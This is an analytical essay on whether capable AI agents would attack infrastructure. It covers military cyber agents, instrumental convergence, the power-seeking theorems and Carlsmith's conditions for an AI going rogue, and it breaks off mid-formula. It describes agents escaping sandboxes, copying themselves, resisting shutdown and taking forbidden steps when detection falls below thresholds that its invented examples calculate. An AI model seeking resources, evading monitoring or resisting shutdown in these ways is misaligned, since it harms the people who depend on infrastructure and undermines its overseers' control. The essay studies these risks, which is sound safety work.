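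Military agents could make choices that their owners would not have approved. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, discuss fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. In their example, a government gives an agent a broad order, such as disrupting another country's elections. The agent decides which organisation to attack, which of its systems matter most, and when to strike, and no official reviews those decisions.

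Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed such an agent by mid-2025. They thought such agents were weakest at making their own decisions in the final stage of an attack. AI agents have since become much better at completing long attacks on simulated networks, but these tests don't show whether an agent would choose its targets sensibly in a war.

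Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states might build such agents and aim them at infrastructure. A state can coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that retaliates if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts it off from the internet. They expect competition to push states into fielding these agents before testing them properly.

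They argue that if a state lost control of one, the result could be far worse than losing control of a robot, because software can copy itself to other computers, while a rogue robot soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. They think AI safety researchers have paid this danger too little attention because it does not depend on superintelligence.

Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than battlefields, and that two simple worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 with no ability to adapt. This is a good answer for a single burst of destruction, but a weaker one for the scenario that concerns them most, in which an agent survives for a long time while people hunt for its copies. Such an agent would have to be robust as well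 as destructive.

Security researchers also use a broader category, highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which includes criminals' agents as well as states'. Such an agent could run an entire cyber operation without supervision, at least as well as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million. No known agent has reached that level in real operations.

Operators could lose control of such an agent in several ways, which differ in whose motive, if anyone's, is behind the harm. The agent's goals might diverge from its orders. For example, an agent built to disrupt a military network might spread into civilian ones and shut down hospitals. An enemy might tamper with the agent and turn it against its owners, in which case the hostility still comes from a person, though a different one. Or several agents might interfere with one another and cause an outage that none of them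 was pursuing.

Losing control of an agent briefly is also very different from losing it permanently. An early agent that escaped control would probably run out of money or computing power. To remain a threat, it would have to keep pursuing a harmful aim while its operators tried to reprogram it or shut it down. Its aims might also drift over time, which could make it more or less dangerous. The most worrying case may be an agent whose original orders were destructive, since it could do great harm without acquiring a new goal.

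Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, suggested to Axios that a state which had already broken into systems critical to food and water supplies could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. In this scenario, the state has hostile plans but doesn't want an outage now. It may only want to keep its access in case of war.

Nakasone's scenario leaves open how the state loses control, and whose motive caused the outage depends on how that happens. If the agent crashes a fragile controller while trying to stay hidden, the outage is an accident, because nobody chose it. If the agent takes a routine message for the order to attack, the cause is a mistaken belief. If the agent has clear information that its government wants to wait, but attacks anyway because an attack would serve the government's wider aims, that is overreach,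 with the government as the employer.

The affected government would have to decide how to respond before it knew which of these had happened. Nakasone said the United States would respond to an attack, and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". Several of the experts Axios interviewed thought accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

### Does the agent's own motive still matter?

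These mixed cases suggest an argument for worrying less about the AI's own motives. Governments and criminals already have reasons to attack infrastructure. If they give their aims to agents that choose targets and timing, patients could die without any agent having formed a hostile goal. The argument is largely right for the people who run a waterworks, because the defences Dubber and Lazar recommend, dividing networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls, help wherever the motive came from.

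Responsibility is a separate question from motive. When a gang orders an attack on a hospital, the gang is to blame. Dubber and Lazar cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap" because the machine isn't a moral agent and it may be unjust to hold any human accountable for what it did. The Morris conviction suggests a partial answer, since a court can punish someone for releasing a program without proof that they wanted the damage. But Morris meant to enter other people's computers. The freight company's staff had no such intention, so any case against them would have to rest on something like careless supervision. A government whose agent carried out a different attack from the one it ordered falls somewhere in between.

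Prevention also depends on whose motive it is. Fear of retaliation deters states from some attacks, but it deters an agent only if the agent's goals or instructions make retaliation count against the attack. An AI company can refuse to serve a criminal group, but screening wouldn't have excluded the freight company, an honest customer with an ordinary job to do. To prevent the agent's attack, someone would have had to find out beforehand how it behaves when it runs short of computers.

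The difference may be greatest when someone tries to call the agent off. A gang that has received its ransom can tell its agent to stop, and so can a government that has agreed to a ceasefire. The order works only if it reaches the agent and the agent heeds it, and neither is certain with a military agent. Its operators may avoid contacting it so that the enemy doesn't detect it, and a cyber dead hand is meant to act when nobody is left to give orders. Operators also have a reason to leave out an off switch, because an enemy might find and use it.

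Suppose two countries make peace while such an agent is still inside one country's water systems. If the agent was only carrying out an order, and it receives and accepts the withdrawal of that order, the danger ends with the war. If it treats the old order as final, or has come to pursue an aim of its own, the peace agreement won't stop the attack, and both governments will have to find every copy of the agent.

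## The argument that an able AI would have no reason to attack

People who think that ability alone does little harm usually say so in interviews and short essays, without setting out each step. In full, their argument has four premises:

1. An agent attacks on its own initiative only if something in its goals favours attacking.
2. An agent's goals come from its training and its instructions.
3. Neither of these gives it a reason to disable a power grid or a hospital, and safety training gives it reasons not to.
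4. An AI depends on electricity, networks and people, so wrecking them would defeat most aims it might have.

Therefore an AI that could attack infrastructure is still unlikely to do so. The first three premises are enough for this conclusion, and the fourth is a fallback in case an agent develops a goal nobody expected.

### What "favours attacking" covers

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, because harm that no agent chose is an accident. But on a narrow reading, the agent's goals must favour the outage itself, and the premise is then false, because the freight company's agent needed computing power and gained nothing from the hospital losing its records. On a broad reading, the goals only have to favour some action that the agent knows will cause an outage.

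The broad reading makes premise 1 defensible but premise 3 harder to defend. Training plausibly never gives an agent a reason to want a blackout, but it is much harder to believe that no task ever gives it a reason to do something that happens to cause one.

A defender can answer that this requires an unusual coincidence. A harmful action must help with the task, the agent must discover that action, and no harmless action can work equally well. An agent booking a family holiday will practically never be in that position. This is fair, but it shows only that such cases are rare.

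### Being clever and wanting something

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker writes in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In despots and killers, he argues, it came from the natural selection that shaped human brains. He thinks people who expect clever machines to seize power are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

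Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar argument in their Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't create an urge to dominate. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct.

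The comparison with animals is a good argument against the film plot in which a machine becomes more and more intelligent until it decides to rule. But an attack doesn't require an urge to dominate. People who wanted palm oil have cleared much of the orangutans' forest without any hostility towards orangutans.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized the separation of intelligence from goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where moving along one doesn't change the position on the other.

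A chess program's goal can be changed without reducing its skill. The program gives each possible move a score, U, and plays the move with the highest score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of U, the program will play the move that used to have the lowest score. It will now look for ways to lose, searching as deeply as it did before.

If the thesis is true and intelligence is separate from goals, an agent's intelligence is not evidence that it is hostile or that it is kind. An agent could use the same planning skill to take a hospital offline or to keep it running. It could also understand exactly what an outage does to patients and give that no weight in its choice. Anyone who uses the thesis to reject the inference from intelligence to hostility also has to reject the inference from intelligence to kindness.

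Pinker has not always treated goals as separate from intelligence. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reproduces a passage in which he calls a system that pursued only one goal, such as making paperclips, "artificially stupid". But if goals are separate from intelligence, an absurd goal doesn't show that a system is stupid. Pinker adds that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power. This point is stronger, but it is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, and people can reasonably doubt it.

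Francis Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He says they absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing, and they use those values to judge what is relevant. An intelligence without such values would have to consider more possibilities than any computer could work through, which philosophers call the frame problem.

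Heylighen may well be right about how today's models acquire their values. But Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build, so it can't show whether an attack is likely. Any argument about likelihood has to rest on premises 2 and 3, which depend on how developers actually train models.

### Trained to do it, or asked to do it

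Heylighen also defends premise 2 most fully. Living things have to keep themselves going, and evolution gave them a drive to do so. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. A language model also lacks this drive, according to Heylighen, and takes its goals from the user's prompt.

LeCun expects people to keep supplying the goals even when machines become better at research than scientists. When he and Manyika discuss a future in which AI systems work like doctoral students under an adviser, he says, "We will still be their boss" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

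Other experts applied this view to two incidents in summer 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broke into Hugging Face. In the other, agents exchanged messages on a public wiki. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". Misra said they communicated because they were rewarded for it, and no security engineer would have allowed such lax sandboxes.

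In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun similarly says that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that such incidents are "totally preventable". According to PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the headlines about rogue machines were the wrong story and distracted from the real problem.

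Misra's claim differs from LeCun's, though the two sound alike, because what training teaches an agent can differ from what people ask it to do. Training teaches the behaviour that earned a reward, which may be something nobody would have asked for. If training rewards agents for communicating, they may look for ways to communicate in places their developers never considered. Misra has therefore explained where the agents' motive came from, but has not shown that they had none.

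So premise 2 is probably true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. In Heylighen's own account of evolution, an animal spits out a bitter berry without knowing about poison, because bitterness has served as a stand-in for danger. Training by reward also uses a stand-in, the score. It doesn't select for survival, so LeCun and Zador could be right that models have no survival instinct. But it could still leave a model pursuing the score, or whatever usually went with a high score, even when that no longer matches what the developers wanted.

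*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a small agent that learned to play a game with keys and chests. The agent could come to value the keys for their own sake and keep collecting them instead of opening chests.

The paper argues that this probably tells us little about larger systems. Any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests, and no known example of a mislearned goal comes close to what it would take for an AI to try to disempower humanity.

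That is a strong reply to fears of a takeover but a weaker one here, because a far smaller error could lead an agent to shut down one hospital for a day. The paper accepts that some errors may arise and escape detection. A model that can explain a mistake may also still make it when its task is at stake, because explaining the mistake is a matter of capability and avoiding it is a matter of propensity.

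### Reasons not to attack

No AI company has an obvious reason to train a model to value blackouts for their own sake, and very few customers would ask for such a model. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can adjust language models to avoid giving dangerous answers, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Pinker expected engineers to build in safeguards from the start, with the same common sense they apply to table saws and space heaters.

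One of the better objections comes from LeCun's own criticism of language models. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that developers can train a model on common questions, but that there is always "a long tail" of others. When one of these comes up, a system that seemed very smart can look stupid. LeCun was talking about wrong answers, but safety training plausibly has the same weakness. Developers can easily think of a user who asks for help sabotaging a power grid, but hardly any would think of an agent that has a freight calculation to finish by a deadline and finds an unfamiliar server that happens to hold patient records.

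Drawing on Heylighen's view, one could reply that a model that has absorbed ordinary human values may not need a rule against shutting down hospitals, just as a new employee doesn't. This is plausible, and it would explain why models usually behave sensibly in situations no developer anticipated. But the agent still has to realise that the server belongs to a hospital and give the patients more weight than the deadline. Only testing can establish how reliably agents do both.

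Pinker also assumed in 2015 that people would have time to correct problems at every stage. He described progress in AI as "hype-defyingly slow", but the models' rapid gains on AISI's industrial range show that it has not stayed slow.

LeCun still believes that AI improves gradually and that an overwhelmingly powerful system therefore cannot appear without warning. The break-in at Hugging Face arguably supports this, because it exposed a problem that developers can now work on. The warning is useful only if they fix the problem before they release the next model, and the time between releases has become short.

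### Dependence on power and people

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the best current models need "massive data centers just to run them", and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Thickstun was explaining why AI is unlikely to spread itself across the internet, but his point also supports premise 4. An AI that blacked out the region around its data centre might well switch itself off. It also needs people to replace broken hardware, deliver fuel and keep the network running.

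However, this kind of dependence is mostly local. A model running in Virginia doesn't depend on a small Texas town's waterworks, and no data centre relies on a hospital's appointment system. Under premise 4, an agent has a good reason to spare the grid that supplies its own computers, and perhaps the factories that make its chips, but hardly any reason to spare the hospital.

The premise therefore holds best for attacks that agents have not been shown capable of, such as blacking out a region for weeks, and least well for a short outage at one poorly defended site, the kind of attack that the evidence on capability makes credible.

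The premise also holds only if the agent's aims extend beyond the attack. A power cut at noon would not hinder an agent that only has to finish a calculation by morning. An agent with longer-term aims would have more to lose, because it would still need electricity even if it had moved to computers outside its developer's control, as Aguirre fears. A defender of premise 4 can fairly say that the agents most able to plan a large attack would also have the most reason to keep the power on, provided they look that far ahead.

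### States that hold access and wait

Governments seem to be a real example of actors that can attack but don't. The state in Nakasone's scenario has already broken into another country's food and water systems but leaves them running. If even a hostile government can hold such access without using it, an AI with no hostile plans should be less likely still to attack.

Whether that follows depends on why states hold back. One reason is that outages have achieved little. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of cyber operations in armed conflict and finds that they helped mainly when the attacker was already much stronger. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyberattacks on communications and energy systems were limited in scale during the critical first phase, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The paper also describes a trade-off between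 speed, intensity and control, in which an attacker who gains one tends to lose some of the others.

This explanation supports the no-motive argument. If governments with armies and definite enemies find outages a poor tool, an agent with an ordinary commercial task will rarely find them useful. Bahrami and colleagues expect outages to become more useful to the states that order them, though. They attribute much of the current weakness to the limits of human labour, such as how many targets analysts can study and how many campaigns a team can keep going, and AI could lift those limits.

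States also hold back because they are waiting for the right moment. Caracas briefly lost power in a cyber operation as US forces entered Venezuela. A government may leave a foreign grid alone for years and then turn it off on a night when a blackout serves its plans, so years of restraint are weak evidence about what it would do that night. Similarly, millions of ordinary runs in which an agent harms nobody are weak evidence about what it would do in the rare run where an outage would help it finish its task.

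The analogy has another flaw. A government usually makes one decision about a foreign power grid, and several officials may have to approve it. Companies run the same AI model in huge numbers of sessions, and the model chooses separately in each one. To match a state's restraint, it would have to hold back in every session.

### What an AI has to lose

States also hold back because they fear retaliation. In a talk at the University of Texas at Austin in September 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared AI systems to an office worker who could embezzle money from the company's accounts. The company doesn't rely only on the worker's good character. Security makes theft less likely to succeed, and the worker would risk legal punishment and other people's disapproval. Carlsmith expects similar incentives to matter for AI systems, at least while they are not vastly more capable than everyone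 else.

For an AI agent, the costs could include having its task cancelled, being shut down or being retrained. A simple inequality shows when they would matter. Suppose that an agent chooses between attacking and doing nothing, and that it attacks only if

p × B > q × L + C

Here p is the chance that the attack works, B is how much success would help the agent's aims, q is the chance that someone catches the agent, and L is what it would then lose. C is the weight the agent gives to the harm itself, or to the rule against causing it. Real agents don't calculate like this, but the inequality separates the things that could keep them from attacking.

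An agent without a survival instinct doesn't mind shutdown in itself, so its L may be very small. LeCun and Zador's point therefore has the awkward consequence that such an agent is also hard to threaten. Shutdown can still be a reason not to attack if it would leave the agent's task unfinished. But the prospect of retraining next month won't deter an agent whose goals don't extend past tonight. Fining the developer won't deter an agent either, unless its goals include the developer's welfare.

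In a hypothetical example, B is 10, L is 50 and C is zero. A clumsy agent with a 20% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught has an expected gain of 2 and an expected loss of 25, so it leaves the hospital alone. A skilled agent with the same goals, but a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of being caught, has an expected gain of 9 and an expected loss of 5, so it attacks. Carlsmith makes the same point about power in general, arguing that the easier it is to get, the less the incentives hold an agent back.

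If C were 20, neither agent would attack. Concern for the harm itself therefore protects more reliably than fear of being caught, because it doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more skilful. If B is zero, skill makes no difference. The no-motive argument is strongest in that case, which probably covers the great majority of what agents do.

### Unlikely is not the same as negligible

The premises support the modest conclusion that an attack is unlikely by default. In most tasks an outage would achieve nothing, safety training discourages attacks, and a very large blackout could shut down the AI itself.

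The four premises do not establish the stronger conclusion that people often go on to draw, that capability can be ignored because the AI has no motive. That conclusion requires the chance of an attempt to be zero, or so close to zero that it wouldn't matter how skilled the AI was or how widely it was used. But each premise allows some exceptions once the objections are taken into account.

Even rare exceptions can matter a great deal when agents are in constant use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that companies start 10 million runs a day and one run in a billion leads to an attempted attack on a hospital, which makes between three and four attempts a year. If 1% of attempts succeed, attacks would disable a hospital about once every 27 years. If half succeed, they would do so nearly twice a year. The agents attempt attacks equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely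 from their capability.

LeCun's own case for calm relies partly on AI's limited capability. 박 reports that LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Carlsmith advises people to keep doubts about capability separate from doubts about motive, and to ask what an AI would do if it had the ability. Someone who feels safe partly because AI systems aren't yet smart enough has a reason to keep measuring their capabilities.

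Capability would matter even if agents never attacked on their own initiative, because people can misuse them. LeCun and Zador say AI will almost certainly be weaponised. Pinker thought the need to recruit and manage a team of conspirators with perfect secrecy, loyalty and competence was a serious obstacle for a would-be mass murderer. An AI agent that can do the team's work removes much of that obstacle.

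## The argument that almost any goal could supply a reason

The no-motive argument is that most tasks give an agent no goal that favours an attack. The standard reply is that an ordinary goal can favour a harmful step if the step helps achieve it, and that a few kinds of step help with nearly any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro notes that "very smart people" still dispute this reasoning.

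### Steps that help with nearly everything

Omohundro set out the full argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In a 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and steal resources. More time, space, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and a goal that is only about chess gives the robot no reason to avoid taking these resources from people.

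Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This definition is compatible with LeCun's point that developers train their models not to do harm, so the two sides disagree mainly about how well such training works. Omohundro was pessimistic, and said in the talk that an intelligent system with a reason to modify itself would treat any barrier as another problem to solve.

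Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: continuing to exist, keeping one's current final goals, reasoning better, having better technology and acquiring resources. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares such goals to putting fuel in the car before driving to another city.

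Popular versions of the thesis often leave out Bostrom's qualifications. An agent has this reason to stay in operation only if its final goal extends into the future. A software agent that can make exact copies of itself needn't protect any particular copy. Extra resources are worth having only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and an agent with no easy way to get or use them may do better without them. Bostrom also finds the word "drive" misleading, because nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although doing so helps people with most of the other things they want.

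Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using resources after achieving it. Bostrom imagines an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again, gaining a little less confidence each time. It would stop when the added confidence no longer justified the resources needed for another check. If the agent gives no weight to what other people lose, it may never reach that point.

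### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Examples like these can't show how common such goals are, because the person making the argument chooses them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something more general in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves among states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

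They define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer affect. V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards when each step counts γ times as much as the step before, with γ between 0 and 1. The fraction at the front turns the total into an amount per step.

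Their toy world has a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave. The left exit leads to a room with one state where the agent can settle, and the right exit leads to a room with two. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The power of shutdown is then 1/2, the average of one random number. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in the better of the two states, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3.

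The theorems don't depend on that random draw. For any reward function, one can list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one exit gives the agent copies of all the options that a second exit gives, and perhaps more, then under certain conditions on the layout, the first exit is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the second. The proof shows that for every reassignment that favours the second exit, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that favours the first.

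A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthened the result. For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown in the toy world is optimal for at least three-quarters of the reassignments. This is because the agent can settle permanently in any of four states, and shutdown can be the single best of them in at most a quarter of cases. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour staying alive even though most are nothing like the game's real score.

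These proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is exactly optimal. They also give equal weight to every reassignment of the rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent doesn't always know its state, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they don't formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

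A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, so optimality may be the least troublesome of the assumptions. Counting all reassignments of reward equally is harder to defend, because developers don't choose rewards at random.

### Most goals and actual agents

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this last assumption in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make this person a robber, but that doesn't show they were close to being one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of options, most ways of reassigning the values favour a crime, yet the person is no more dangerous than before. We therefore learn little about an agent that developers have trained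 with some care from what most reassignments would favour.

Thorstad also alters the toy world by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. But if a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

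These objections make the theorems a poor way to forecast behaviour, but they weaken Omohundro's original argument less. The makers of a chess machine know its goal. Similarly, we can see that the freight company's agent would do better with more computers, and would fail if someone switched it off at midnight, without averaging over all possible goals. The agent would have no reason to choose Dreamland, because the calculation would never get finished there.

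J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis relies on inferring what an agent is likely to pursue from what would be useful for it to have. This objection applies even when the agent's goals are known. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by gathering resources first. Thorstad makes a similar point about scruples. Money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank just because he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

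Gallow then works out what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. Between any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or several stages, Gallow finds that the agent leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes, the first is its favourite only one time in five, so it will usually wait.

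An agent that prefers options leading to later choices may still risk its survival. Gallow describes a game that an agent can either end safely or continue by playing a round of Russian roulette, which leads to further choices if it survives. An agent with random desires will often play the round. Gallow finds no general tendency towards self-preservation or acquiring resources. Gallow partly accepts that agents would tend to preserve their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

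One of several replies, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), also starts from random final goals, but concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney accepts that the claim may be of little use for prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It helps little in predicting an attack on a single hospital, because control of one hospital's servers falls far short of that.

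*The Veto Variable* (2026) derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence rather than from the random draw. But it concedes Gallow's point that knowing the direction without the magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

Random desires are a poor model of real agents, a worry Gallow calls fair. Companies train agents to finish long tasks, which usually require computers, time and access. Training may therefore make agents more interested in resources than random desires would, but it may also make them more reluctant to do harm. To find out which effect is larger, we have to look at a particular agent and its options.

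### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith attempts this in the second essay of a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, admitting that some of his own earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. The essay lists what has to be true before an AI "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways that are harmful and that nobody intended. The conditions are roughly these:

- **Planning.** The agent can compare plans and carry one out, and its behaviour in this case really does come from a plan. A language model might be able to plan without its output coming from any plan.
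- **Coherence.** The agent sticks to the plan for long enough, instead of dropping it for some other priority.
- **Considering the option.** A rogue plan is among those the agent considers. It may miss one that it would have liked.
- **Goals about the world.** The agent cares at least a little about what its actions bring about.
- **Enough time.** The goal extends far enough ahead for the agent to get the power and use it. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, there may be no time to break into other computers.
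- **Incentives.** All things considered, the rogue plan is better by the agent's standards than its best permitted plan.

Carlsmith thinks current agents already meet many of the conditions before the last one, and that companies are working towards most of them because a good assistant needs to plan and follow through. The time condition is less certain to be met, since many useful tasks are short. Carlsmith expects the worst kinds of power-seeking to require patience. A smaller grab for resources requires much less. The freight company's agent, for example, only has to look ahead to the morning.

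Carlsmith is least sure about incentives. They depend on how good the permitted plan is, how much the agent wants what success would bring, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to succeed, and how much it wants to avoid failing. Convergence arguments usually cover only how much the agent wants what success would bring. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In Carlsmith's framework, a step has to be better than the best permitted alternative, not just better than doing nothing.

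### A task worth 100

An invented example shows how much the alternative matters. Suppose an agent has a task worth 100 by its own standards, and permitted means succeed with probability 0.6. The permitted plan is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. A forbidden step would raise the chance of success to 0.7, but if someone detects it, the task fails. If *d* is the chance of detection, the forbidden plan is worth

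(1 − d) × 0.7 × 100 = 70(1 − d)

This exceeds 60 only if *d* is below 1/7, or about 14%. If the detection rate is 10%, the forbidden plan is worth 63, so the agent has a reason to cheat. If the rate is 20%, the plan is worth 56, so the agent does better by following the rules.

Now suppose training has given the agent an aversion to the forbidden step, which lowers the plan's value by 20 whether or not anyone notices. The forbidden plan is then worth 70(1 − d) − 20, which is at most 50. That is less than 60, so the agent isn't tempted at any detection rate.

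The agent's goal was the same throughout, but whether it had an overall reason to cheat depended on its opportunity and its scruples. The same agent might behave perfectly for months and then cheat on the day the monitoring system breaks down. The agent's decision depends on its own estimate of *d*, so a company with excellent monitoring could still fail to deter an agent that doesn't know about it.

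The aversion settles the matter here because the forbidden step gains the agent so little, 10 at most. Other numbers make the same aversion less effective:

| Situation | The forbidden step pays only if detection is below |
|---|---|
| Original example, no aversion | 14% |
| Aversion worth 20 | never pays |
| Aversion worth 20, but the step raises success to 0.95 | 16% |
| Aversion worth 20, but permitted means succeed only one time in ten | 57% |
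| Aversion worth 20, but the task is worth 1,000 | 11% |

The fourth row is probably the most worrying, because it describes an agent whose task is nearly impossible and who therefore has little to lose by breaking the rules. Only a detection rate well over 50% would stop it. The last row shows that an aversion of fixed size matters less as the task becomes more important to the agent.

Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an AI wants, from "option control", which shapes what it can do. He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on extreme versions of each, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power. A mixture of both keeps his office worker from embezzling. In the original example, where the task is worth 100, either a detection rate of 15% or an aversion of just over 10 would be enough, and having both would give some protection if one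 failed.

Carlsmith also explains why scruples might matter less for a vastly more capable AI. If it has many ways to reach the same goal, it can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out, such as one its developers never thought to discourage.

### From taking resources to causing an outage

None of this yet explains why an agent would attack a power grid or a hospital. The convergent goals are staying in operation, gaining resources and avoiding interference, and destroying things isn't one of them. An agent that wants computers generally needs them to work and to have electricity.

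The theorems also suggest reasons not to attack. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their results suggest that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, because that would leave the robot with fewer options. Similarly, a working power station leaves more options open than a wrecked one. The tendency Gallow describes, to leave less to chance, may also count against an attack, since the consequences would depend on how people responded. And an outage is hard to overlook, so in the example above it would raise the chance of detection.

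To apply to infrastructure, the argument must therefore also assume that agents sometimes face situations where getting or keeping what they need involves disrupting a system people depend on, and where they don't find a less harmful way that works as well.

This could happen because the disruption is a side effect, as when the freight company's agent takes over the hospital's servers, or because it removes an obstacle. Bostrom concludes that an agent with a goal as harmless as calculating digits of pi would in many situations have a reason to eliminate potential threats to itself, if it could. 80,000 Hours argues that an AI with goals its designers didn't want may expect them to reprogram it or turn it off, and may therefore act first.

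The obstacle version requires much more than the side-effect version. The agent would need a goal that lasts well beyond the attack, a belief that people are going to interfere, and good grounds for thinking that an outage would stop them rather than provoke them. In the side-effect version, the agent only has to want something other people are using and give too little weight to what happens to them. The side-effect version is more plausible for the agents that companies run today.

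It also avoids part of Thorstad's criticism. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He mainly objects that nobody has argued well for the third. An agent could take over one hospital's servers for a night without pursuing power that far. But his bank robbery example still applies, because an agent that cares enough about the patients will leave the servers alone however useful they are.

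Theory can't settle how often the further premise is true. Gallow thinks the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair" and calls for more empirical work. The premise is probably false for most tasks, because an agent that needs more computing power can usually ask for it or rent it. Companies can make the premise true less often by improving the permitted option. If the agent in the example could request extra computers and raise its chance of succeeding by permitted means from 0.6 to 0.7, it would gain nothing from the forbidden step, even if it had no scruples and nobody was watching.

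## Harm done in the course of an assigned task

Some tasks are impossible by any permitted means. The invented agent with a task worth 100 and an aversion of 20 to the forbidden step would then get nothing for following the rules, and cheating would pay whenever

70(1 − d) − 20 > 0

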